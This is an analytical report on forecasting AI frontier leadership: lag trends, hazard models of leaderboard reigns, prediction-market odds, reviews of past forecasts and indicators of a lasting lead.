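Extrapolating a trend in the lag is riskier than assuming the lag will stay near its average. In January 2025, Chinese developers seemed to be catching up quickly. They had taken 14 months to match GPT-4, but only 4.3 months to pass o1-mini with DeepSeek-R1. o1-mini came out 18 months after GPT-4, and a straight line through those two lags reaches zero for American models released in May 2025. But Chinese developers took eight months to pass GPT-5, which came out that August.

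The pace of frontier progress can also change suddenly. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024. A line fitted to earlier scores would have predicted only about half the progress of the next two years. Extrapolation can also be too optimistic. In a survey about 2025, some forecasters expected scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to around 90%, partly because scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle of the range. Scores ended the year near 80%, which Epoch AI found puzzling in a later review because the arguments for a higher score had been sound.

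### Counting past reigns

Another approach starts from how long earlier leaders stayed in first place. The median since GPT-4 is about seven weeks. Suppose that a leader is equally likely to lose its place in any week, however long it has been there, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Half of all leads then survive seven weeks, a quarter survive 14, and in general

chance of lasting t weeks = 0.5^(t/7)

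This gives a lead about an 8% chance of lasting 26 weeks and a 0.6% chance of lasting 52.

GPT-4 led for almost exactly a year. Including GPT-4, the index has had 18 leaders up to June 2026, and with 18 attempts the chance of at least one year-long lead is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^18 ≈ 10%

GPT-4's long lead could therefore have been luck, but it hints that very long leads are more common than the formula implies.

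The other leads make luck a less likely explanation. Under a constant hazard with a median of seven weeks, the average lead would last about ten weeks, because a few long leads would pull the average up. The 16 completed leads after GPT-4's averaged a little over seven weeks, and none reached 100 days. Their lengths varied less than a constant hazard implies, probably because several companies release new models every few months. In a race like that, even 0.6% may overstate the chance of a year-long lead. GPT-4's lead probably lasted so long because few companies could train a model on that scale in 2023.

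The important question is then whether the race will change again. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the next lead begins in a new regime, in which the median lead lasts 52 weeks. That might happen if automated research sped up one developer and its rivals couldn't copy the gains. The chance of a year-long lead is then

0.85 × 0.006 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 8%

Almost all of the 8% comes from the second term. The 15% is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

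| Chance of a new regime | Lead lasts 26 weeks | Lead lasts 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 11% | 3% |
| 15% | 17% | 8% |
| 30% | 27% | 15% |
| 50% | 39% | 25% |

The length of leads in the new regime matters less. With the chance held at 15%, a median of 26 weeks gives a 4% chance of a year-long lead, and a median of 104 weeks gives 11%. Better data on past leads would barely change any of these figures, because the past contains only one possible example of the other regime.

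A forecaster can also use the calculation to decide when to change their mind. A 13-week lead is fairly unusual in the present regime but normal in the new one, so it should raise the probability that the regime has changed, from 15% to 35%. That probability rises to 62% after 26 weeks and 83% after 39 weeks.

These figures are for single models. Company reigns last longer, and the median for those after GPT-4's is 11 weeks. With that median and no new regime, a company has a 19% chance of leading for at least 26 weeks and a 4% chance of leading for at least 52. With a 15% chance of a new regime, those chances rise to 27% and 11%. The 26-week figure may be slightly low, because two of the eight completed company reigns lasted more than 26 weeks and another fell two days short.

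A company can also stay in the lead for a long time by a small margin, as OpenAI did in 2025. This is why the example question asks about the size of the lead as well as how long it lasts.

### Modeling the race

A forecaster can't estimate the chance of a new regime from past leads, and so needs a theory of what would cause one. Gan's model of two rivals and RAND's simulations of two economies are attempts at such a theory, but their results depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much of a leader's progress followers can copy.

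Choosing the right kind of model is also difficult. Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automated AI research might go:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress keeps accelerating.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over the work in the same way, but each improvement takes so much more effort that progress levels off.
- **Bottleneck:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, but the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace.
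- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The first could open a large gap between developers, but the second and third probably wouldn't. The fourth might, depending on whether rivals can hire equally good people.

The experts at the workshop behind this list doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. Someone who expects fast progress can blame a model's failure at a simple task on poor software tools and predict that better ones will fix the problem, while someone who expects slow progress can dismiss a newly automated task as one of the easy ones.

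Structural models are more useful for conditional forecasts. Gan's model can't predict whether the United States will keep its lead, but it estimates that halving the spread of American methods would lengthen China's catch-up time by about three months, a specific figure that critics can dispute.

### Asking experts and crowds

Experts and traders can take account of things that no formula includes, such as a rumored release. Traders did well on one question about the frontier, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, where people bet play money on ranges of scores. Their odds implied a middle estimate of about 172 in March and about 174 by April, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Adding the usual 14 points a year to the best score in early March would have given about 169. A new release could still raise the record by 31 December, and the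 question doesn't cover how far behind the second company will be.

Traders have done worse at picking the leader. In December 2025, the prediction market Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March, as The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports. But the March ratings in Stanford HAI (2026) put Anthropic first and Google third. If that order held at the end of the month, the forecast failed. One common way to score it is the Brier score,

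(probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The traders scored 0.55, while someone who had just said 50% would have scored 0.25.

A single miss proves little, since about a quarter of well-calibrated 74% forecasts should fail. But a simple base rate would have given a lower probability. If companies hold first place on Arena for about as long as on Epoch AI's index, a leader in mid-December had about a 39% chance of keeping first place without a break until the end of March. Google could also have lost first place and regained it, so its chance of being first at the end of March was somewhat higher.

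Some prediction markets are so small that their prices mean very little. A copy of Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* from May shows a 9% chance that a Chinese company's model would top Arena's text ratings at any time before 2027. On Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, ByteDance, a Chinese company, alone had a 15% chance. If the two markets measure the same thing, at least one price must be wrong. Some of the difference may be because the first market requires a strictly higher score than every other model, while the second uses rank. But traders had bet only about $10,000 on the first market, and nothing on Alibaba in the second.

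Experts and traders can also disagree. In August, Kalshi traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60% chance of winning the LiveBench coding contract. A panel of eight experts cited by 商傳媒 gave median estimates of 35% for Anthropic and 37% for OpenAI, and 9.5% for companies without a contract, such as Abacus.AI. Seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI model specialized for coding was most likely to change the outcome.

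Several of these questions were still open in early December 2026:

| Question | Last known odds | Closes |
|---|---|---|
| Which company leads LiveBench coding? (Kalshi) | Anthropic near 60% (August) | 31 December 2026 |
| Will a Chinese company top Arena's text ratings? (Polymarket) | 9% (May) | 31 December 2026 |
| What will be the highest score on Epoch AI's index? (Manifold) | 28% for 170–175, 45% for more than 175 (April) | 31 December 2026 |

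All these odds are months old, and the strongest models have changed since. More recent odds come from a question that has already closed. In mid-October, Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model that month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to 商傳媒. OpenAI had the top score on Epoch AI's index at the time, so the market's odds were a poor general ranking.

None of these questions is about whether one company will open a large gap and keep it. Forecasters who want a crowd estimate of how long parity will last would have to write their own question.

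### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading companies would diverge because they had stopped publishing their most important ideas. He expected some to pull far ahead and open-source developers to find it much harder to compete. He was partly right about open models, which were almost level with the frontier that summer and have since trailed by months. But they have stayed close enough to matter, and no company has stayed far ahead for long.

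He also warned that, without much better security, American companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Nobody has shown publicly that China stole such a breakthrough, but a successful theft might stay secret, so the prediction is hard to score. He gave too little weight to independent work, such as DeepSeek's on reasoning models.

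In January 2025, just after DeepSeek-R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that several companies could build good reasoning models only because this kind of training was still at an early, cheap stage. He predicted that this would soon stop being true as everyone scaled up. That hasn't happened so far. In the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were about as far behind as they had been over the previous two years, and more of them were near the frontier.

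Amodei expected AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. His main forecast was that if export controls kept China from getting that many chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI, at least for a while, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. It is too early to judge this forecast, and its condition may never be fully met, since the US government now allows some sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei also had a commercial interest in restricting Anthropic's competitors.

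*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described a leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, with China about six months behind in mid-2026. The figure for China was very accurate, since Kimi K3 was probably three to seven months behind when it came out in July. The lead over American rivals was too large, at least for public models. OpenAI was about two months behind Anthropic in August and level with it in November. A company with a much better private model could still have been three months ahead. *AI 2027* described one plausible course of events, so a wrong detail counts against it less than a failed prediction would.

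A forecast about AI leads should specify what result would make it correct. Air Street Press (2025) summarized one prediction from the State of AI Report, an annual report on the AI industry, as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." The full version gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples of a major leaderboard. Before the prediction was graded, the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained that the result should cover broad ability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar."

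In July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development ranking. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit, while acknowledging that the model led on one task, not overall. By the earlier standard, the prediction was a miss, or at best a partial success. Counting it as a miss would reduce that year's hits from two to one out of ten predictions.

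The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it has made. The grades are self-assigned, but the report publishes the reasons for them, so readers can spot generous ones. According to the report, the misses were mostly wrong about timing and less often about direction. Timing errors are a serious weakness in forecasting parity, because the direction is often easy to guess and the dispute is over a matter of months.

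Two of the report's open predictions for 2027 are relevant to large gaps. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model. Like Aschenbrenner's warning, it can come true without anyone outside the company finding out. The other is that an autonomous team of AI systems, given equal time and compute and free to choose what to study, will beat human-led research on new models. This prediction is much easier to score if a company publishes the experiment.

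### Signs that should change the forecast

Five signs bear on whether a new regime has begun:

| Sign | Change that makes a lasting lead more likely | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on hard tasks where no model is near the top score | The lag grows | Open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests |
| Delay between internal use and release | The leader's delay grows | 6 to 15 weeks for the strongest models of 2026 |
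| Research speed-up | One developer speeds up and its rivals don't | About twofold at Anthropic; none measured at Google DeepMind in October |
| Compute shares | The leader's share grows | 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, 10% in China |
| Success of distillation | Followers learn less from the leader's answers | Z.ai gave up on copying Fable, but campaigns against other Claude models were very large |

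A change in the opposite direction makes continued parity more likely.

The lag on hard tasks is the best single guide because it measures the gap directly. Easy tests can hide a gap because scores converge near the ceiling even if abilities still differ. Recent evidence on hacking shows that strong abilities are still spreading. Epoch AI gave Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 published security fixes for Firefox and had it work out how to attack versions without them. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, though the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

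Toner and colleagues recommend that companies disclose the gap between the models they use internally and the ones they release, because a company that relies on AI for its research has more reason to keep its best model to itself. A longer delay before release makes a lasting lead more likely if staff are using the model for research, but not if the company is keeping it out of use because of safety concerns.

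A research speed-up matters for a lead only if competitors don't get it too. Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's internal measure, Claude led 26% of the company's measured work on new models in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still set the tasks and supervised the work. Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google would be more informative than another one from Anthropic. Forecasters should also watch which tasks AI takes over. Toner and colleagues rank these from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, generating ideas, and setting strategy. They suggest using the time AI takes to master each lower level as a rough guide to when it will reach the top, because clear evidence about the top level may come only shortly before full automation.

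Compute shares change slowly, which makes them easy to track. China trails in the size of single sites as well as in total compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the capacity of a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the biggest in the world. Among American companies, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. At those rates, the ratio between them changes by only a third each year, so compute alone won't produce a sudden lead.

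Distillation is the hardest sign to interpret, because counts of copied answers are a poor measure of how much copying helps followers. A better test would be to compare how quickly followers match models they can query with how quickly they match models they can't, such as Anthropic's Mythos line. If they take much longer to match the second group, querying has been helping them a great deal.

How far a sign should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it is in the new regime than in the present one. If a sign is three times as likely, the chance of a new regime rises from 15% to about 35%, and the chance of a year-long lead rises from 8% to 18%. The signs are not independent, however. If a company has a much better private model, that alone might lengthen its release delays, speed up its research and leave competitors further behind. Treating five such signs as independent would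 raise the chance of a new regime to 98%, which is much too confident.

The companies' decisions can outweigh all five signs. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period for AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then called for slower development but gave no specifics. If Anthropic slows down alone, its rivals are more likely to catch up or pass it. If both companies slow down and Google doesn't, Google could end up with the next long lead.
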